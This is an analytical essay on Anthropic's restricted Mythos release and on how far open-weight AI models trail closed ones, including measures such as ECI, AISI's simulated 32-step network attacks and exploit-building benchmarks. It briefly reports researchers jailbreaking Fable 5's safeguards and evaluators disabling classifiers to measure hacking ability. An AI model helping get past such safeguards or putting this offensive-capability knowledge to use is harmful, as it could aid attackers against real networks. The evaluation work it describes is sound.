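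Another explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to the public. The Decoder mentioned this view among critics, and it is plausible for April, since the model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run. Calling a shortage a safety measure would also have made the company look better. But a shortage cannot explain why Anthropic treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently in June, since they are the same model with different safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered in April.

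Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, observed in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's safety measures repeatedly served its commercial needs. Companies such as Anthropic spend billions on a model, and Chinese developers then distil it and give away something nearly as good. To avoid becoming interchangeable suppliers, the companies need direct relationships with users and data on how people use their products. The customer data that Anthropic keeps to catch misuse could one day improve its models, although Anthropic said it would not train on it. One safeguard, which Anthropic at first hid from users, limited Fable 5's help to people building rival frontier models. Anthropic justified this limit by the danger of speeding up less careful developers.

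Thompson sympathized with the cynics but thought that the model was more capable and that the cautious release was justified. In his view, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments. He both respected and feared that sincerity, because people convinced of their good intentions may find it easy to excuse taking more power. A company can be right about a danger and still choose the responses that suit its business, so this criticism doesn't depend on Mythos being weak. That makes it more useful than the charge that the warnings were marketing.

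Another charge is regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write or enforce rules in its favour, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Andrew Ng accused closed developers of something close to this after the Hugging Face attack. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei rejected a ban on open weights. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, replied in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company just wanted to ban everything that made such models good.

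Much of Masnick's argument was about distillation, which Anthropic wants the government to act against. He regards it as learning from another model's answers rather than theft, and thought the complaint hypocritical from a company that had paid authors a large settlement for building a library of pirated books. He doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. He also thought limits on open models would lead the next generation of developers to build on Chinese ones.

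Amodei had denied wanting to shield Anthropic from competition, and the tests he proposed would bind closed models too. His answer has some support, since Anthropic was the first company whose model the government forced off the market, and it fought the order. But the proposals could still suit Anthropic better than open developers, who have fewer remedies when a model fails a test, and action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's investment. Masnick therefore has good grounds for saying that Anthropic would benefit from its proposals. But evidence is lacking that Anthropic invented or inflated the cyber risk to obtain them, and AISI's tests confirmed an important part of that risk.

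### The June release

Marcus thought the release of Fable 5 settled the question. Two months after the panic, anyone who paid could use the model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described a routine of "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warnings, and that Amodei and Jack Clark, while at OpenAI, had been among those who presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish.

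The release is weaker evidence than Marcus supposed. Anthropic had said from the start that it aimed to sell such models once it had good enough safeguards, and it kept the less guarded Mythos 5 restricted. The company therefore never put on general sale what it had called too dangerous. The absence of a catastrophe in those two months also does not show that the April warning was false, because the public did not have the model.

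Anthropic cannot claim vindication either. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days, which suggests that Anthropic had been too confident in them. Its defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, resembled its critics' argument in April. That defence is compatible with its earlier warnings, because one jailbreak may expose little of what a model can do. But Anthropic was asking others to trust its judgement both when it warned the public of the danger and when it told the government there was hardly any, and it had the most to gain from being believed each time.

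## How far open models trail closed ones in general ability

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which ends once attackers can download a model that is as good. How soon that happens depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Estimates of this gap published in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of them concern general ability, a mixture of coding, mathematics, science and office work. They differ partly because people measure the gap in different ways.

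### Time lag and score gap

The time lag is the number of months since a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. The score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on the same day. Suppose that five models come out in one year:

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed A | 100 |
| 1 April | Closed B | 106 |
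| 1 June | Open X | 104 |
| 1 August | Closed C | 116 |
| 1 October | Open Y | 112 |

On 1 June the best closed model, B, has 106 points and the best open one, X, has 104, so the score gap is 2 points. B was also the first closed model to score at least 104. It came out on 1 April, so the time lag is two months. The same calculation on later dates gives these results:

| Date | Score gap | Time lag |
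|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 106 − 104 = 2 | 2 months |
| 31 July | 106 − 104 = 2 | 4 months |
| 1 August | 116 − 104 = 12 | 4 months |
| 30 September | 116 − 104 = 12 | 6 months |
| 1 October | 116 − 112 = 4 | 2 months |

When Closed C is released, the score gap becomes six times as large overnight, but the time lag grows by only a day because closed models had already reached X's level on 1 April. The lag grows by a day each day, even in June and July when no closed developer releases anything, and it falls only when a better open model appears. The lag is the same on 1 October as on 1 June, but the score gap is twice as large because closed models improved faster in between.

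The time lag also measures only past progress. On 1 October, it shows that Open Y is as good as closed models were two months earlier. It doesn't show when an open model will match Closed C, which is what someone planning a head start wants to know.

The same thing happened with real models in April 2026. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with 151.0 points, when the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 158.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.7. The score gap grew from 7.6 to 10.7 points, while the time lag grew from 153 to 156 days.

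### Epoch AI's estimates

In 2024 Epoch AI, using an earlier method, estimated the lag at about a year. Much of that lag was due to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and, Epoch AI found, led the index for roughly a year. No model since has led for much more than three months. Closed rivals were also slow to catch GPT-4, so the early lag wasn't only due to weakness among open developers.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three, with an average score gap of 7 points. Both figures were very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. The lag also varied widely over time. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

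In May 2026, Epoch AI made the next estimate, which covered 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with an interval of 7 to 11. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval and the two averages cover periods of very different length.

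The two figures for May seem inconsistent. Epoch AI later found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models would need about seven months, not four, to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from the word "significantly". ECI scores are uncertain. In the data behind the May estimate, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap. To allow for this, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so an open model could "catch up" with a closed model that was probably better.

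For example, suppose the best closed score rises to 153 on 1 November and 156 on 1 February, and the best open score on 1 June is 152. Going by the scores alone, closed models passed the open one in November, so the lag is seven months. But if the data cannot reliably separate 152 from 153, Epoch AI's rule treats the open model as level with the November one. The lag is then counted from February, which makes it only four months.

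Epoch AI reported that its estimate would rise from four months to six if the open model had to outscore the closed one. That leaves a difference of about one month. At 14 points a year, the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to roughly six to nine months, so six months is at the low end of the range. The best closed models' scores also rise in jumps, so dividing by their average rate of improvement can give only a rough answer.

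Six months is the better estimate of how long open models took to match a closed model's level, while four months is closer to the shortest time they might have taken. The lenient rule also shortens the measured lag when benchmarks are noisier, because noise makes more models look equal.

### The record since 2024

The table shows both measures, calculated by the stricter rule, for some of the leading open-weight models on the day each came out. The calculations use each model's plain score from Epoch AI as of 1 September 2026.

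| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 months |
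| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

The individual figures are rough, because most of these scores could be off by a point or two. They also measure the lag on the day a new open model arrives, when it is shortest. The day before Moonshot announced K3, the lag had reached almost eight months. K3 cut it to just over four months and halved the score gap.

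Between January and April 2026, open models fell further behind closed ones in points, but their lag in months shrank slightly, because closed models were improving quickly and open developers were keeping pace. The same period could therefore be cited as evidence that open models were falling behind or catching up, depending on the measure.

The top closed score then jumped again. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a record 174 points. The trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier models was at about 168 that week and would not have reached 174 until about April 2027. Fable 5.2 was about 17 points ahead of K3, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the September data, and the time lag had grown to just over eight months.

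Those two figures are upper limits because the September data predates several open models released in the autumn, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and new releases from DeepSeek and Meta that Interconnects covered in October. If one of them matched Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June, the gap in November would have been under 12 points and the lag five months. The November jump therefore probably widened the score gap beyond its July level, but it is uncertain how far open models trailed at the end of the year.

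### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It covers the 23 open models, out of 324, that set a new open-weight record on that index. For each one, the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's release. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June.

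GLM-5.2's lag was twice as long on the ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis rated it level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. On Epoch AI's ECI, GPT-5.4 scores more than four points higher, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. The two indexes combine different tests, so a model that is unusually good at some of them will do better on one index than on the other.

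Artificial Analysis also revises its index as models master the older tests. In June, yaroslavvb recorded 60 points for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2. By September the company had replaced some tests with harder ones, and Fable 5 had 50 points, though it had not become worse, according to a company post archived by The Code. A score gap is meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the index, and a 9-point gap on one version may not equal a 9-point gap on another. Today's tests are also so hard that models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where small differences can change their order and therefore the measured lag.

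Headlines tend to feature the comparison most flattering to open models. When Kimi K2.6 came out, Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reported that it scored 54 points and the best closed models 57 on the same index. GPT-5.5 came out three days later. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) said K2.6 and two other open models offered "comparable intelligence" to leading closed models at between a sixth and half of the price. K2.6 was then almost 11 points behind on the ECI.

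Developers can also choose their comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That count would put K3 far ahead of Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI puts it level with Opus 4.8 and nearly four points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Brand complained to Lambert in July that each side responds to a new release by citing its favourite benchmarks, so the same model can appear to be at the frontier or a year behind it.

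#### Public and private tests

AI developers can raise their models' scores on public benchmarks by training on the questions themselves or on large numbers of practice tasks that closely resemble them. The scores then become a weaker measure of general ability, just as exam marks are a weaker measure of what else pupils know if they practised the exam questions beforehand. Developers can't train for private benchmarks as easily, because the testers keep the questions secret.

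An analysis in the spring of 2026 compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each level. This gave about 110 measurements. Open models trailed by about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both types of benchmark, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

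The difference suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. Epoch AI considers this plausible and warns that its own estimates may understate the gap for the same reason. If so, open models may be further behind on unfamiliar tasks than their scores indicate.

Other factors could explain part of the difference. Testers often run open models through an outside hosting company that promises not to keep the questions, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Many models have also never been run on some of the tests, so the researchers had to judge whether a missing model would have changed the result. Several "private" benchmarks were not fully private, and some closed developers had seen parts of them. These problems could make the lag on private tests look too long, so the estimate of eight to ten months is less certain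 than the contrast between public and private tests suggests.

The growth since January 2025 contradicts yaroslavvb's finding that the lag shrank after December 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from the different starting points. DeepSeek V3, which had the longest lag in yaroslavvb's series, came out less than four weeks before R1, one of the open models that have come closest to closed ones on the ECI. A series that starts with V3 therefore tends to show open models catching up, while one that starts with R1 tends to show them falling behind.

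#### What counts as a release

Every estimate of the gap depends on which models researchers can test. Closed developers do not release everything they build, and Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public results. With restricted releases such as Mythos Preview, the best closed model can therefore be more capable than the best one measured. Brand expected the best models to be available to fewer and fewer outsiders, while slightly weaker abilities became cheap and common.

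Even models that reach the public may be months old when they are released. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated a wait of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February and counting to the release of Fable 5. Chinese developers used to publish their weights within about a week of finishing training, Lambert said. The lag between closed and open models can therefore be several months longer when measured from the end of training than from release dates. This difference matters for judging who is better at building models, but less for judging what attackers can use, since most of them cannot use an unreleased model.

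Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but published the weights 11 days later. K3's lag is 4.4 months if measured to the announcement and 4.7 months if measured to the release of the weights, which is the date that matters to anyone who wanted a private copy. Lambert thought the true delay might be a month longer, because such a large model takes time to set up, adapt and offer at scale. Brand was more optimistic, since developers now give hosting companies the weights and the necessary software in advance. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights were published, which supports Brand's view about renting the model. It doesn't show that retraining the model is easy, and Brand also expected that to be very hard.

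People also confuse open models with Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model released in May 2026, scored 153.6 on the ECI when the best open-weight model had 151.0. An estimate of how far China trails the United States would have to include Qwen3.7-Max, but an estimate for open-weight models should not.

### What the gap means in practice

A lag of several months may matter a great deal for one job and hardly at all for another. Lambert made this point in April in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), objecting that a single number doesn't show which abilities a model has. He sees closed models as stronger across many less common tasks. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, he also sees them as more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

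Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, had tried K3 on real programming by July and placed it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. His estimate agrees well with the ECI, where K3 scores 157.3, between GPT-5.4 at 156.5 and GPT-5.5 at 158.7. K3's code was simpler and easier to read, but OpenAI's coding tool then found rare cases that K3 had missed. Brand also used the weaker GLM-5.2 for routine tasks because it was fast and good enough.

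Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, for early chatbots, reasoning models and agents, and chose benchmarks that mattered in each. The agent-era benchmarks covered practical work in software engineering, web research and office tasks. They ran most of the tests themselves and averaged the results into one score for each model.

In every era, a closed model jumped ahead and open models then caught up. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months, until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

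That conclusion is less reliable than the data behind it, because the pattern of halving across three eras rests on only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose where each era began. They started the agent era with Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting with that model would show a much smaller improvement on the earlier 8.5 months. Their measure also covers only the time open models take to pass the first leader of an era. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, closed developers had released several better models.

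K3 had a higher average than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work in their own office. They said Anthropic had built better products around its model and that benchmarks, especially public ones, are an imperfect guide to real work. Still, they considered K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that had made Anthropic rich, whereas in their view nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

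Open models became useful for paid work in 2026 while still trailing closed ones. For a company that needs ordinary code, the gap may no longer matter much. It still matters for the hardest tasks, such as finding new proofs or drugs, which Brand expected the best closed models to dominate for a long time. The lag can also differ between fields, so the lag in hacking ability has to be measured separately. In September, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

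### Forecasts and outcomes

In February 2026, Lambert observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk that open models are closer than ever to closed ones. He expected open models to keep trying to catch up without succeeding. In April, he forecast that they would fall further behind because closed developers could better afford the high cost of training. He was surprised that this had not already happened in late 2025.

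By July he thought the gap was "going the opposite direction", a fair reading of that month's evidence, since K3 had just halved the score gap. After the closed models' jump in November, his original forecast may still turn out to be right, depending on how the autumn's open models score.

Brand recalled that the two of them had also predicted, at the end of 2025, that the gap would stay within a few months. That forecast has largely held, but Brand admitted they were lucky not to have said whether they meant three, six or nine months. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made a bolder forecast in *Prediction*, that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

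The lag between open and closed models is better described as fluctuating than as static or closing. Epoch AI's averages of three and four months look steady, but by the stricter rule, the lag on release days has varied from about one month to seven. The lag did shrink from about a year in 2024, and again in the weeks after K3, but it was shorter in January 2025 than at any later release in the table. Closed developers jump ahead, and the lag grows day by day until open developers catch up with part of the jump.

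An open model would match Claude Fable 5 in general ability in late October 2026 if the lag were similar to K3's, or in early January 2027 if it were similar to GLM-5.2's.

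## How far open models trail in cyber ability

The lag in general ability is only a rough guide to when attackers will be able to download a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April, so several organisations have measured hacking separately. Most of their estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies with the kind of hacking tested.

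### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, but its July study was its first public estimate of how far open models trail. The study tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out.

In one part of the study, the models attempted 70 short tasks. Each tested one skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would normally need. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years of work in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and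 writes) per attempt.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the other part, the models attempted the 32-step network attack on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

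Together, the two parts gave the estimated lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Open models were still progressing slowly that autumn. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models came closer in ability, because closed models had started to improve faster. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. At the slower rate, a lag of six to ten months means closed models can handle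 tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the faster rate, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this rough calculation, defenders had less time to prepare in 2026, but the difference in skill was at least as large as before.

AISI also compared costs at developers' advertised prices. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

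An attacker could make 71 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually fails, and V4-Pro fell well short of finishing. The costs per task are more informative because they compare successes, though only on tasks easy enough for both models to solve reliably. AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services, so the real costs may differ.

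A more important limit is that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released no later than February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### Estimates by CAISI, Epoch AI and others

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI had on short tasks, which makes the lag four months. Overall, it rated the model level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the lag six months. The shorter lag in hacking fits Lambert's guess in April that open developers might keep up better there than in other fields.

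But CAISI's hacking tests were public, so developers could have trained for them. On a private CAISI test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored far below Opus 4.6. Training for the tests probably doesn't explain the whole hacking result, because AISI used different tasks and found the same lag.

To combine the results of many tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing. The method finds an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task that best fit the results, assuming that the model's chance of solving the task is

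1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points stronger would therefore have odds of ten to one on the same task, or a 91% chance.

This method gives each model a single score for hacking, which can hide large differences between skills. One of CAISI's tests, CTF-Archive, uses 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. The order of the two closed models was reversed on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

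CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers and other outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer would have got less hacking help from them than these scores suggest.

On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's cyber ability using a version of its capabilities index built from cybersecurity tests. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, at 162. The best closed models by then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advised caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

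Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer than AISI's, and much of the difference comes from the end date each uses. AISI measures the lag up to the open model's release, while Epoch AI measured it up to mid-October, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3's lag would be about five months.

Another study produced a similar figure by measuring how long a task each model could complete. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of an issue of Clark's newsletter, reports that the researchers had ten security professionals help estimate how long a human expert would need for 291 tasks. They then calculated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months.

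The same study, agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, shows how much a result can depend on the computing budget. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, that length rose to 10.5 hours. An older model with a large budget may therefore do more damage than a newer one with a small budget. The lag between open and closed models depends less on the budget, as long as both get the same one. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 short tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

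### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it published the model's scores on two tests, and they give opposite impressions. The figures, in per cent, come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |

On CyberGym, a model looks for known flaws in a program's source code and confirms each one by making the program fail. ExploitBench tests the next step, exploiting a flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

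ExploitBench scores a model on how far it gets towards a working attack. The model earns credit for reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and changing the program's memory at will, controlling which instruction runs next and, finally, running code of its own choice. CAISI counts 16 such achievements for each flaw. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, although it never ran its own code.

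A downloadable model has caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, as measured by CyberGym, but is far behind at producing working exploits, as measured by ExploitBench. ExploitBench matters more for judging the danger, because an attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without one. CyberGym also can't show whether one of the leading models is much better at finding flaws harder than those in the test, because the three in the table score within a point of each other.

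Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on tasks that rewarded it for finding flaws, which may have raised its CyberGym score more than its general skill. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including some in the Linux kernel, and rates over 1,000 of them as critical or high severity.

Z.ai only fine-tuned GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, but the model's ExploitBench score more than doubled from 24.4%. This was a larger improvement in exploit-building than Z.ai had intended. A developer that wants a model to find flaws for defenders may therefore also make it better at attacks.

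Even on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below Mythos 5, it was not far behind in time. Its score was only about 3 points below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 4.7 months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The gap with Mythos 5 was large because closed models had improved so much between April and June. The comparison with Mythos Preview slightly favors GLM-5.3, since CAISI seems to have scored models more strictly than Z.ai. It gave GLM-5.2 three points less than Z.ai did.

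Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month before GLM-5.3's launch, was much further behind on this test. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 trailed GLM-5.3 by 22 points, although the two tied on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. The open model that is best at office work or programming may therefore not show how much open models can help an attacker.

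### Why long attacks separate models

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but almost seven on the simulated network. One explanation is that small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps and one that succeeds at 95% would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. In a 32-step attack with one try at each step, the first would succeed in 72% of attempts and the second in only 19%. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete the attack in only 3% of attempts.

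Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is weaker than in this example. But each retry uses up tokens, and the model has to keep track of which passwords it has found, which machines it controls and what it has already tried. If it loses one password, it may waste the rest of the attempt.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three kinds of tests. K3 did well on short technical tasks, including browser exploits and forged certificates. It also became the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but never finished. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed any of these scenarios, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. In the hardest tests, which involved looking for unknown flaws in real targets, K3 made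 progress but had no confirmed successes. Irregular concluded that open models lacked reliability and efficiency over long attacks more than they lacked security knowledge.

AISI was less sure. It pointed out that a model may stall because one step is too hard or because it can't keep to a long plan, and that the record of how far it got doesn't show which. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped, which looks more like a single obstacle than a build-up of mistakes. If one step is the obstacle, an attacker who knows how to do it could do it by hand and let the model continue.

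In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests, so on this measure K3 was at about the level of a closed model five months older. K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed six and seven.

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate, however, if failed attempts carry no penalty. With a one-in-ten chance each time, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two. The extra 20 attempts take time and money even on a simulated network, and on a real one they would also give the defenders 20 more chances to notice.

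### What simulated networks leave out

The 32-step network has no human defenders, security software, or penalties for setting off alarms. Its designers also built a route through it from beginning to end, which a real company's network may not have.

These omissions affect the estimate of the danger more than the estimate of the lag, because open and closed models face the same simplified network. But a real defence would be more likely to stop clumsy attempts, so the less reliable open models might trail by more against well-defended targets. On the other hand, the tests measure what a model does alone, and a criminal with some skill could get more out of it by helping it past a step where it stalls.

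AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks that were more realistic and better protected than those in its earlier tests. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The new networks had basic defences such as antivirus software running on every machine. They still had no human defenders, cloud services or penalties for setting off alarms, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Both models used the same software and hacking tools. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

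*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither model completed the attack on the third and hardest network. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful attack cost about $42.

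Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. A model that completes three out of ten attacks could plausibly have a long-run success rate from about 7% to 65%. The results do show that K3.1 Pro was not far behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Open models had therefore repeated at least part of the jump that closed models made in the spring, which could not have been predicted from the July study.

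### Whether open models have reached the level of Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and slightly below it on ExploitBench. Lambert's claim in October that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures" was therefore too strong. But GLM-5.3 had caught up in finding known flaws, if Z.ai's CyberGym score is right, since it did as well on that test as the newer Mythos 5. An attacker could therefore download that skill, and nearly the same skill in building exploits, 4.7 months after Anthropic's announcement in April.

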